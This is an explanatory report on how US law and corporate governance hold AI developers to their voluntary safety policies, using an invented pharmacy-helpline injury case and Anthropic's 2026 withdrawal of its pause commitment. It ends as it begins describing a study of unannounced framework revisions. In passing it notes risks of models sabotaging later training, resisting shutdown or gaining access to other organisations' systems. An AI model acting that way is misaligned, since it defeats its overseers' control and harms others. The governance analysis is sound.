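# Who answers for harm when AI companies change their safety policies

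## Company AI policies and the ways a company can be made to answer

Companies that build artificial intelligence publish documents describing how they test their models, what work they will refuse, what customers may do with the models, and how a model should respond to its users. Most of these commitments began as voluntary. The company writes the policy, judges whether it has complied, and can change the text, as Anthropic did when it dropped a commitment to pause. If someone is later harmed, it is unclear whether the company, its directors, the customer who deployed the model, or nobody has to answer for it.

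### Four kinds of policy

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing AI models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and on what the developer will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. It applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

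Ethical principles are shorter and vaguer, and mostly concern the kinds of work a company will take on. Google's AI Principles, which date from 2018, are an example. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, and a customer who breaks it can lose access. Rules for model behaviour cover what the model does in a conversation, such as when it should refuse or how it should respond if a user seems to be in danger. OpenAI publishes such rules in its Model Spec, and Anthropic in a constitution for its model Claude.

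Hurwitz and Lu (2026) observe in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that when someone offers a standard as evidence, judges look at whether it fits the defendant and the risk at issue. So a promise to test for bioweapons is poor evidence in a suit over bad medical advice.

In this invented example, a developer called Halden publishes rules for how its model behaves, including a promise that a panel of pharmacists will check the model's answers to several thousand questions about medicines before every release. In March Halden deletes the promise, and in May it releases a new model without the check. A pharmacy company builds a helpline on the model. In August a customer named Ruth asks the helpline whether she can take two of her prescriptions together. It wrongly answers yes, and Ruth suffers permanent kidney damage.

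### What accountability requires

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to somebody who can question it and impose consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to see what the company did (information). A competent body must be able to make the company justify it (debate). That body must also be able to act if the justification is inadequate (judgment).

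Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that contain AI as "strong" and the AI companies' voluntary commitments as "failing". The FDA reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, keeps a database of injuries and malfunctions, and can pull a device from the market. Its advisory committees hold public proceedings. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI far more capable than people, and no outside body could require the company to explain the decision. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, depends on the companies' goodwill for access and cannot block a release.

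These ratings are one analyst's, on a scale he devised himself, and he is perhaps too severe about information, since the companies publish a good deal, even if they choose what. His ratings for debate and judgment are much harder to dispute. Suppose a journalist notices Halden's edit in March and writes about it. Halden may be embarrassed, but it doesn't have to explain itself at a hearing, and nobody can order it to restore the check.

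A lawsuit meets all three parts of the test. The claimant can demand internal documents, the company has to answer under oath, and a judge can order it to pay or to stop. But Ruth can sue only from August, after the injury, and she still needs a legal claim that fits her case.

### Four routes into court

The general pattern in American law looks like this, though details differ from state to state.

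| Route | Who may sue | What they must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured person, or the family after a death | The company owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury | Compensation, plus punitive damages for reckless conduct |
| Strict liability | The injured person | The model is a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the injury; carelessness is beside the point | Compensation, plus punitive damages on proof of worse conduct |
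| Consumer-protection law | Mainly public officials; in many states also consumers who lost money | An unfair practice, or a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | An injunction, civil penalties, refunds |
| Public nuisance | Public officials; a private person only with an injury different in kind from everybody else's | Unreasonable interference with the safety or rights of a community | An order to stop, or to pay for putting things right |

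Negligence is the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, according to Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. It covers any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury, including the careless storage of a model that thieves then steal. Ruth is in a strong position to claim negligence because her injury is physical. If the helpline had only frightened her or cost her money, she would probably have no negligence claim, because courts recognise a duty to prevent emotional and financial harm only in narrow circumstances.

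Her difficulty is causation. Even if she proves that Halden was careless and that the model's advice injured her, she must also prove that the carelessness caused the injury. To do that, she has to show that the pharmacists would have caught this error and that Halden would then have fixed the model or held it back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, thinks this requirement will defeat many claims because nobody can trace the chain of causes through the inside of a model. Ramakrishnan replies that judges already relax the requirement when it would shut out a whole class of people with good claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 appeal about a patient who had taken twice the maximum dose of a drug, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens,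 a jury may find that the act caused the accident.

That reply works well for Ruth, because the pharmacists were there to prevent exactly the kind of accident she had. It would work less well for someone hurt after a company dropped a broad, loosely described "evaluation", because nobody knows what the test would have found.

She also needs an expert to explain to a jury what a careful developer does, and she may have trouble finding one, because many of the leading outside evaluators used to work for the big AI companies and rely on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts ease this burden by letting a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone when the malfunction is plain, but Ruth can't count on them to do so.

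If the model is a product, she could sue under strict liability and would not have to prove that the company was careless. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, though the European Union has answered the question in its product liability directive. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule.

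Strict liability is also less strict than its name suggests. One of the main tests for a defective design weighs the product's risks against its benefits, which in practice is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. And some courts try to keep the maker's conduct out of the trial. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a manufacturer may not defend a design by showing that it met industry standards, because such evidence draws attention away from the product. By the same reasoning, a court might exclude Halden's deleted promise from a strict-liability trial.

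Consumer-protection law instead covers what Halden told the public. A state attorney general can sue without showing that a missing test injured Ruth or anyone else. Penalties often apply per violation, so misleading a large number of customers can get expensive. However, the money mostly doesn't go to injured people like Ruth. A consumer who sues under these statutes may get a refund for the service but no compensation for an injury like the one to Ruth's kidneys.

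Public nuisance is the least certain of the four. Officials have used it against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results. A California appeals court in 2017 upheld an order that paint companies pay to clean up older homes, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court in 2021 threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. The harm must extend beyond one injured customer, so the claim might fit a case in which a model helped attackers shut down a city's hospitals.

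### How a published policy enters the case

None of these routes makes it unlawful in itself for a company to break or delete its own policy. The policy can matter to a case only in three other ways, and deleting the promise in March affects each one differently.

The commonest job is as evidence of what the company knew and what it could have done. Halden's promise shows that Halden understood, well before August, that its model might give dangerous advice about medicines. It also suggests that Halden thought a check by pharmacists was practicable. Hurwitz and Lu, who collected 107 reported cases about industry standards, find that courts treat a company's internal policies as relevant but not decisive, and that the policies cut both ways. A company that followed a sensible policy can point to it as proof of care. One that departed from its own safety practice, and so increased the danger,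 hands the other side an argument. (They disclose that ChatGPT helped to draft the survey, and they don't present the sample as complete, so the broad pattern deserves more trust than the fine detail.)

Deleting the paragraph does little to protect Halden here. It can truthfully say that it broke no policy in force in May, but the jury must decide whether a reasonable company would have released the model without the check, and Halden still knew about the risk after the deletion. Defendants are often protected when a standard was published after the event, because judges are wary of using it to prove what people knew beforehand. That doesn't help Halden, which made its promise before the event. Its reason for the change might help. If its files show that the pharmacists missed most errors and that Halden had replaced them with something better, the edit starts to look like diligence. If they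 show that the check would have delayed the launch by three weeks, the jury may see conscious disregard of a known danger, which is a ground for punitive damages.

Other developers' practices matter as well. A popular argument holds that voluntary commitments become, over time, a legal standard of care, which is the level of precaution that a court expects of a reasonable company in the same position. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, companies work out how to keep their promises, the workable methods become best practice, and best practice becomes the basis for negligence suits. X-rays offer a precedent. Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen first showed what they could do for diagnosis in 1895. American courts were admitting the images as evidence by 1897, and surgeons soon heard that they should take them in difficult cases for their own legal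 protection.

Sources disagree about how far this process has gone with AI. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?*, courts already use frameworks such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, to define the standard of care. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts have adopted few AI standards, and expect them to appear first as material for expert witnesses. Their account is safer to rely on because few AI injury cases have reached a judgment. If they are right, a company could also use a defence that Corporate Compliance Insights anticipates, arguing that no settled standard existed at the time and that the claimant is judging with hindsight.

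Ruth's case gets much stronger if every other developer has pharmacists check its model. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung group breaches of safety-oriented industry standards with breaches of safety statutes, which courts often treat as powerful evidence of negligence.

A company can still be liable for dropping a check when its competitors have all dropped it too. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugboats that missed storm warnings because they had no radio receivers. Their owner lost even though it was not customary in the trade to carry radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". An industry therefore can't lower the legal standard merely by dropping a precaution together. But this can make claims harder to prove, because the jury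 has no careful competitor to compare the company with and has to imagine what one would have done.

A policy can also be used as a statement that people relied on. Ruth could claim that Halden misled her, but she would need to have known about the promise, and hardly anyone reads a developer's behaviour rules before ringing a pharmacy helpline. An attorney general would have an easier case, because the test is generally whether the statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers. Safety claims in advertising carry the same risk. Hurwitz and Lu point to the litigation over Tesla's driver-assistance software. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered the company to pay more than $240 million over a fatal crash, after the family's side had argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers.

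On this theory, deleting a policy early and openly helps the company. If Halden announced in March that it was ending the check, then by May there was no false promise left to rely on. A quiet deletion is much riskier. If the sales brochure still mentions the pharmacists, or if the company said the March edit only tidied the wording, then the public has a false picture of the new model and Halden is responsible for it.

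Third, a policy may show that the company took on a task. People usually have no duty to protect strangers, but someone who starts protecting them can become liable for doing it badly. Ruth would argue that Halden took on the job of screening its model for drug errors. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts usually want more than a well-meant written programme. The claimant must show that someone relied on the undertaking or that it left people in more danger than before.

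Ruth did not rely on any statement from Halden, but the pharmacy company may have. It might have skipped its own review of the helpline because it had read that Halden's pharmacists did one. As the rule is usually stated, this kind of reliance by a go-between can be enough. In that case, the deletion helps Halden only if the pharmacy company heard about it in time to do its own review.

Given all this, a cautious lawyer at Halden will worry that the company would have been better off never making the promise. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is real and extends to safety testing. A company that tests for a danger and records the results may be able to show that it took care, but it has also created proof that it knew about the danger. He finds this especially troubling for frontier AI because so much of the expertise needed to discover the risks is inside the companies. Negligence law does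 give companies some reason to test. A general counsel can tell the board that careful testing will help the company in front of a jury, and that silence is no defence if the danger was foreseeable anyway.

### Where each party stands

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that an AI system is legally property and cannot be sued. They worry that its independence also shields the people around it. The user can say they typed only a general request, the deployer that it did not supervise each answer, and the developer that it supplied a tool with many other uses. A California statute blocks the simplest version of this defence by barring defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy.

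Halden, as developer, faces all the arguments above. The pharmacy company is the deployer, the business that put the model to use, and it has its own duty of reasonable care to Ruth. It chose to put a general-purpose model in front of patients, and a jury might well wonder why no pharmacist was checking the answers. If Halden's usage policy required customers to have a professional review medical advice, Halden will cite it as proof that the pharmacy company is at fault. If the model counts as a product, strict liability can extend to every business in the chain of distribution. The two companies may have agreed by contract which of them reimburses the other, but that agreement doesn't bind Ruth.

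Ruth's own conduct will come up too, because in most states a jury can reduce an award by the claimant's share of the blame. Both companies will want to know whether the helpline told her to consult a doctor and whether she ignored it. If she had passed the helpline's advice on to a neighbour who then fell ill, she might have been sued herself.

Halden's directors are the hardest to hold liable. An executive who personally takes part in a wrong can be liable for it, but a director who only sat on the board that approved the March edit generally isn't liable to an injured customer. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if the board in bad faith failed to set up any system for monitoring central risks, or ignored clear warnings from one.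 Such claims are notoriously hard to win, and any money recovered goes to the company. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further and make officers and directors pay personally when a developer wrongfully causes a catastrophe without having hired credible outside investigators. That rule would not help Ruth, because damage to one person's kidneys is not the kind of catastrophe he means.

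## Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when no other company had a safety framework of this kind. The policy included a promise to stop developing and releasing more capable models if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place first. Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. No law had required it, and Anthropic announced the change on its own website and gave reasons. The case therefore shows fairly clearly what holds a company to a voluntary promise when the company openly decides to withdraw it.

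### The promise and its escape clause

The original policy consisted of if-then rules. Anthropic described levels of dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and matched them with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to reach the next capability level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its February announcement that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank, hoping to fill them in later. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They include classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons.

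The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception considerably, saying it might lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also press the US government to act.

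Anthropic put this in a footnote, and many people concluded that the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression.

Anthropic therefore gave up less in February than it first appears. But the old exception would have been awkward to use, because Anthropic would have had to point to a rival's failings and argue to the government that the danger called for regulation, and outsiders could have questioned whether those claims were true.

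### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends the industry measures but doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't.

Anthropic's unilateral commitments are modest. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. If a model has enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, for instance by tampering with the training of later models, Anthropic mainly promises to describe the model's capabilities, the monitoring and the level of risk. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it lists projects such as keeping central logs of all critical development work and building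 an internal testing team that finds more weaknesses than paid outside testers do.

The industry recommendations are much tougher. Under them, a developer whose model could automate AI research should make a strong argument that even users backed by a major state could not use it, or steal it, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require about "SL4" security, a standard from the research organisation RAND meant to stop state-level hackers from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to Williams and Freund, this level of security was a commitment in the old policy and is now only a recommendation. They also noticed that radiological and nuclear weapons were dropped from the list of risks without explanation, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the removal either.

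In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which it defined in February as one that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it must wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither situation is likely to arise often, because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart and a single careless competitor cancels the duty to match the others. When one rival adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant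 effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is one of two new documents meant to make up for the lost pledge. It is a public list of goals for security, alignment (getting models to act as people intend), safeguards and policy. Anthropic will grade its own progress and says the goals are not "hard commitments". It also says it will "strive to avoid" making goals easier simply because it failed to meet them.

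Anthropic issues Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and still go ahead, partly because rivals' models are dangerous too. If it uses this reasoning, which it calls marginal risk analysis, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

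Most decisions belong to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who carries out the policy. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, have a smaller role.

| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report and the development or release plans that go with it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Trust |
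| Approving a Risk Report when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in going ahead | The board and the Trust must both give explicit approval |
| Changing the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Trust |
| Choosing outside reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board and the Trust; since April 2026 the Trust must approve the choice |

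Version 3.0 required outside review only if a Risk Report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had redacted the report so heavily that an outside safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust could determine that the redactions were that heavy, but Anthropic decided whether the model was highly capable. In February, Anthropic said none of its models yet required a review, though it was already running trial reviews.

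Reviewers get a version with almost nothing blacked out, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can say that the company is wrong about the risk, but they can't stop a release, and Anthropic doesn't have to wait for them. A separate outside check, roughly once a year, covers only whether the company followed its own procedures.

### Anthropic's reasons, and how good they are

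Anthropic mainly argues that the public's safety depends on all the developers together. If a careful company stops while the others carry on, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told *TIME* that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company concedes in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

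This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one for the rewrite, because the old exception already dealt with reckless rivals. Williams and Freund explain that the rewrite changed the starting point. Before February, Anthropic started from strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. It therefore goes ahead by default unless it has a reason to stop, and it judges for itself whether it has one.

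Anthropic's argument about incentives is more persuasive. Under the old policy, if assessors found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to add enormously expensive safeguards or pause. The assessors therefore had a motive to find that the model hadn't crossed it. Karnofsky says he felt a great deal of this pressure, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

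Ambiguous evidence makes such pressure more dangerous. Anthropic reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such a study ends. Anthropic also doubts that a single company could build some of the higher safeguards. RAND calls its top security standard, SL5, "currently not possible".

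Anthropic still has a motive to avoid finding that a model is highly capable. Such a finding can bring in outside reviewers and, in the two situations in the appendix, require Anthropic to wait. The motive is probably weaker than before, because less depends on the finding.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. They think a pause would have been a believable warning because it required a sacrifice, and that it might have pushed governments to act. They don't think Anthropic will achieve the same effect by admitting to unacceptable risk in a report and defending the release anyway. Nobody can know how a pause would turn out until a company tries one, but Karnofsky expects a lone pause to go badly in the present political climate, because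 the evidence wouldn't convince sceptics and rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

They also think other companies may copy the weaker promises and leave out the new reports. And if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve a collective problem, it should be lobbying harder for it.

Their most telling criticism concerns promises Anthropic could have made on its own. It could have set a minimum level of staff or money for the goals in its Roadmap, or required board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Neither would cost much or let a careless rival take the lead, so the collective-action argument is no reason to leave them out.

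They defend the update by arguing that Anthropic's other options were worse. Keeping the pledge and honouring it would have meant falling behind. Keeping it but relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. In their view, dropping the pledge and explaining why was at least honest. They had never thought a pause likely.

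They're right that it was better to be honest, but honesty meets only part of the test of accountability that Rost borrowed from Mark Bovens. Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework", as Williams and Freund put it. The Risk Reports give outsiders more information, especially about models Anthropic uses internally, but no new power to act on it.

### Who could have stopped the change

Inside the company, the board could have refused the change. The Trust had only a right to be heard on changes to the policy, though its power over the board could give its advice some weight. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, states that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Trustees who objected strongly enough to a policy could in principle replace the directors who approved it, though that would be a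 drastic response to a disagreement over one document.

Even this power has limits in the listed company. The seven founders control a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He regards the Trust as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. Ordinary shareholders have even less say, and Anthropic warns that they may find it difficult to replace directors and managers (Law360, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*).

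Nobody outside Anthropic could veto the change. Anthropic sets out its legally required commitments in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it could rewrite its voluntary policy without changing them.

It's hard to see who could have sued in February, because a negligence claim requires an injury. If a Claude model later contributed to a disaster, the old pledge would help show that Anthropic had long understood the danger. But the claimant would also have to prove that Anthropic would have paused had it kept the pledge, and the company's lawyers could point to the escape clause and to outside experts who never expected a pause.

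A state attorney general might argue that Anthropic misled its customers between 2023 and 2026 by letting them think the pledge was firm. The footnote and the company's power to revise the policy would be obvious defences. The attorney general would also have to show that the pledge mattered to reasonable customers, most of whom had probably never heard of it. As in the Halden example, announcing the change openly also helps the company.

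Some employees may have relied on the pause pledge more than any customer did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for one responsible practice or another. Someone who turned down a better-paid job because of the pledge would have a real grievance. But a court would usually look for a clear and definite promise, and a policy that the company could always revise is unlikely to qualify.

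Shareholders might also have been able to sue to enforce Anthropic's public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Members of the public can't sue to enforce it, because Delaware law reserves that right for shareholders with a minimum stake. The minimum is 2 per cent of the shares in a private company, and 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less, in a listed one.

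The listing therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. Two per cent of a company worth $1 trillion is $20 billion, while $2 million bought about 18,800 Anthropic shares at the closing price on 30 November 2026. The suit would still be hard to win, because judges generally accept the balance directors strike if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved the decision. A board that had read Anthropic's collective-action argument and agreed with it would probably meet this test.

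### A resignation and four revisions

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that he warned of human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the subject surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). According to the newsletter, he considers current models low-risk.

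Coxon's complaint was much broader than the February rewrite, but resigning and speaking out is one of the few checks on the company that doesn't need management's approval. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use contracts that would discourage former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and to let current staff report violations anonymously. A resignation can embarrass a company and attract legislators' attention, but it can't force the company to answer anything.

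Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times in little more than three months, reaching version 3.4 by 8 July. In April the company added that it might pause even outside the two situations in the appendix. In the July version it says that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is weaker than the statement it deleted, because the company can consider a pause and decide against it.

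Another, more substantive April revision lets the Trust require Anthropic to arrange an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, however capable the models are. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly. This allows somebody other than management to start a review, although the review may be private.

In July Anthropic stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, and gives everyone else with clearance a lightly redacted version. Its reasons, the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth, are plausible. But Anthropic relies on staff who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer people can now compare the two. In the same revision, Anthropic agreed to disclose where it has made redactions.

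Anthropic also changed the definition of the threshold for automated AI research, on which the highly capable label depends. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic may soon have to make such a judgment. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI describes a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. The estimate shows how much may depend on a definition that Anthropic writes and applies itself, although METR was not measuring the same thing as the threshold.

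### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. It also says that smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time.

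Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons. Amodei presented this as the company's own choice, and he still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

The delay is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the February argument. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in a race this close, and Anthropic evidently thought it could delay that long on its own. It doesn't follow that the company could survive an open-ended pause, which the old policy might have required.

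Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the more basic problem that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The company also decides when its security is good enough. It could quietly start the run in December without breaking any rule in its safety policy.

Other critics consider the delay far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risks very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. On that view, Anthropic's six-week delay matters mainly as a precedent.

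### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had filed the public version of its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November, in an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. The prospectus is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the risks also include the company's relations with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation.

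In the draft that Wang and Soni reviewed in September, Anthropic described its safety work as "resource-intensive" and the returns on it as unclear. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety, though it had said separately that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing in a sample week in July. It also told investors that continuous, overlapping releases were "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

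Mowshowitz read the October filing closely and thinks that Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and that it doesn't intend to slow frontier AI development by itself. However, Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay. According to Tech Trenches, the filing mentions a recent decision to postpone pretraining a new model for "more than a month", among warnings that safety measures could cost revenue and let competitors get ahead.

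Securities law treats statements in a prospectus more strictly than those in a blog post. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus contained a false statement about something important to investors, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone lied. The company has very few defences, but directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Later essays, interviews and policy updates mostly fall under the general anti-fraud rule, which requires a shareholder to show that the company deceived investors knowingly or recklessly and that the deception caused a loss.

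How much protection investors get depends on how specific a statement is. In the draft, Anthropic said it believed the market would reward trustworthy AI. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. Courts are also lenient about lofty codes of conduct. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code, because the court considered the code aspirational. A judge could easily see the goals in Anthropic's Roadmap the same way.

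Concrete claims about safety are riskier. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's statements about its safety record, including its accident rates. A judge allowed the case to proceed, and it settled for $265 million. A statement that Anthropic has postponed a training run is also a claim of fact, which is why Tech Trenches, though sceptical, believes the company did postpone something.

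Warnings protect a company only if they are candid. In 2021 an appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing privacy failures as something that might happen when it allegedly already knew of one. A developer that had already shortened its safety tests could face the same claim if it warned that it might have to shorten them.

None of this stops Anthropic from changing its safety policy again. A company that sincerely tells investors about a commitment and later drops it has usually not made a false statement. Shareholders would have a much stronger case if they could show that Anthropic kept advertising a commitment after deciding to abandon it. They might also complain that the company was too careful, but the warning that safety could reduce revenue is a good defence against that complaint.

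Any damages would go to investors who lost money on their shares, not to people hurt by a model. The prospectus could still help injured people in a negligence case. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that its models might resist being shut down or gain access to other organisations' systems, so it would struggle to persuade a jury that such harm was unforeseeable. According to CBS News, Anthropic also acknowledges there that people may sue it over harm from its models and that its insurance may be inadequate. Having just raised $81 billion, it could pay for most injuries even if its insurance fell short, though perhaps not for the catastrophes its safety policy addresses.

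## What developers changed in their safety frameworks and what they announced

Anthropic announced that it was dropping its commitment to pause and gave its reasons, so people who disliked the decision could argue with it. Developers also make many smaller edits to their safety frameworks, and most readers learn about those only from any blog post or changelog the company publishes with the new text. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has revised its framework four times without publishing either.

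The frameworks are hard to hold a company to even before they are changed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so the youth of the field may not fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. Many of the thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them. The scores cover only written commitments, so a careful company with a thin document does badly. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of its framework.

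Stelling and colleagues also noticed that some commitments had become weaker between versions. They argue that without a change log and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. A company might delete a test because the test measured nothing useful or because the model was going to fail it, and the edit would look the same. In the Halden example, a jury would care a great deal about the reason for the deletion.

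### How Zhu counted the changes

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute set out to measure how much developers change in their safety frameworks without reporting it. Zhu gathered the published versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and anything each company had published about its revisions. Seven companies had issued more than one version. From these, Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments.

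A commitment here is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however loosely, in wording that ranges from "must" to "may". Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu recorded new commitments as additions.

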